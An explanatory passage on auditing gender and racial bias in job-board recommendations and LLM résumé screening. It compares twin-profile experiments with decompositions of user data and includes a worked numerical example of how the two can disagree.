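| Stereotypically male wording (standard deviations) | +0.13 | +0.02 |

Each of the 172 most common words and phrases in the ads was scored from 0 to 4 by how many outside sources (earlier studies, two surveys and ChatGPT) linked it to one gender. Patience, maternity leave, regular hours and facial appearance came up more often in ads that only women saw, while leadership, night work and travel came up more often in ads that only men saw.

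Job boards spread job seekers across vacancies to avoid crowding, so twin profiles can get different ads by chance even if a board ignores gender. But chance would not consistently give men the jobs at larger firms and women the ads with female-typed wording. These differences appeared in the first lists, before the profiles had applied for anything or any recruiter had reacted to them. The boards must therefore have used the declared gender, or conceivably the name, to match people to ads. The pay gap in those first lists was not significant by itself.

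Later rounds tested whether behaviour adds to the gaps. The share of recommendations that only one twin received rose from 9.7 to 17.6 percent, and the gap in female-typed wording grew from just over 0.04 to over 0.10 standard deviations. The other gaps showed no clear trend. Lists diverged more for pairs whose profiles recruiters had viewed more often, which suggests that the boards learn from recruiters' reactions. Zhang and Kuhn consider this evidence only suggestive, since a shortage of workers in an occupation could increase both profile views and the variety of jobs on offer. The French audit could not have detected such a build-up because it collected each person's recommendations only once.

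The effects are small partly because of the study's design. Both twins already worked in the same narrow occupation and wanted to stay in it, which left little scope for the boards to recommend different jobs to each. The fake users also applied for whichever jobs were listed first, while a real user with unusual tastes might apply for others and so change the board's recommendations.

Zhang and Kuhn point out that the boards were in effect using gender to guess who would want flexible hours or no travel, which helps women with typical preferences and hinders other women. They suggest that boards ask people directly. MUSE has information about preferred hours, contracts and commutes, but gaps remain between women and men with the same criteria, so asking does not remove every difference.

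### Language models that screen résumés

Researchers have applied the same method to large language models, which employers can use to judge résumés. A model that sees the whole résumé can respond to the applicant's name, so it is not group-blind in the way MUSE is.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 6,007 real American entry-level job ads. They wrote pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white, and asked each model for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

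GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, returned a yes for only the white name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. That is a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs, larger than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 models released since then, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

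Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers adjust models after their initial training, but the experiment did not test this. The claim about 2023 also rests on a single model. Size may matter as much as date, since Meta's small model had a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names and its large one had almost none. The newest model in the test dates from April 2026, and the GPT-5 models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems now on sale.

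The direction of the gap can also depend on what the model is asked. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. They asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the person and what to pay. Across all models, women were 14 percent more likely than men to get the job, and they generally got higher ratings for the same résumé. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar overall and at most 11 cents, in one model's offers in consulting.

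The models favoured women in hiring and men in pay, so an audit of only one would have missed the other bias. Telling the models to be fair or asking them for reasons did not reliably reduce either bias. Asking for reasons also made them up to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone, so a change in the prompt can affect hiring more than the candidate's name does.

### Why the two designs can disagree

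Both designs compare men and women who are alike, but they hold different things equal. Let $f(z,r,g)$ be the outcome for someone with covariates $z$, other inputs $r$ and gender $g$, and let $p_W(r \mid z)$ and $p_M(r \mid z)$ be how common $r$ is among real women and men with those covariates. The gap at equal covariates is then

$$\underbrace{\sum_r \big[f(z,r,W) - f(z,r,M)\big]\,p_W(r \mid z)}_{\text{effect of the gender entry}} + \underbrace{\sum_r f(z,r,M)\,\big[p_W(r \mid z) - p_M(r \mid z)\big]}_{\text{differences in the other inputs}}.$$

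A paired-profile experiment gives both profiles in a pair the same $r$, which sets the second term to zero. It therefore measures only the first term, averaged over invented people instead of real ones. A decomposition measures the sum of the two terms. In MUSE the first term is zero because gender is not an input, so the entire gap that Bied and colleagues found at equal covariates comes from the second.

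A paired experiment and a decomposition of user data can find gaps with opposite signs. Suppose a job board recommends jobs paying 2,000 euros a month, but adds 50 euros for women and subtracts 500 for anyone who has had a career break. Among people with the same search criteria, 30 percent of women and 10 percent of men have had a break. A paired experiment would find that the board favours women by 50 euros. In the user data, women's recommended jobs would pay 1,900 euros on average and men's 1,950, so a decomposition would find a gap of 50 euros in men's favour. Both results are correct, because the experiment measures how the board responds to gender, while the decomposition measures the difference in what women and men with the same criteria are recommended.

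Zhang and Kuhn describe their design as a clean measure of bias that needs no regression controls for skill. That is true of the first term, so the paired experiment is the better test of whether a system treats people differently because of gender. But MUSE would have received a perfect score on it, despite the worse fit for women.

Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applications, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Evidence that the software ignores names would help Workday answer a claim of disparate treatment, but it would not answer a claim of disparate impact, which could rest on how the software scores career gaps or colleges.

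Experimenters must also choose what counts as an identical profile. French job titles often have a masculine and a feminine form, such as *vendeur* and *vendeuse* for a shop assistant. Bied and colleagues' causal diagram for MUSE includes language as a route from gender to the inputs. An experimenter who changed only the gender field would find no effect on MUSE's recommendations. One who also changed the job titles in the CV might find an effect, and would move part of the second term into the first.

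An auditor with access to the system can measure the first term by changing the gender entry in real files. To measure the second, the auditor keeps each woman's search criteria and qualifications but replaces her other inputs with those of a man who has the same criteria and qualifications. Replacing only one input, such as the number of children or the CV text, would show whether that input lowers the fit for women.
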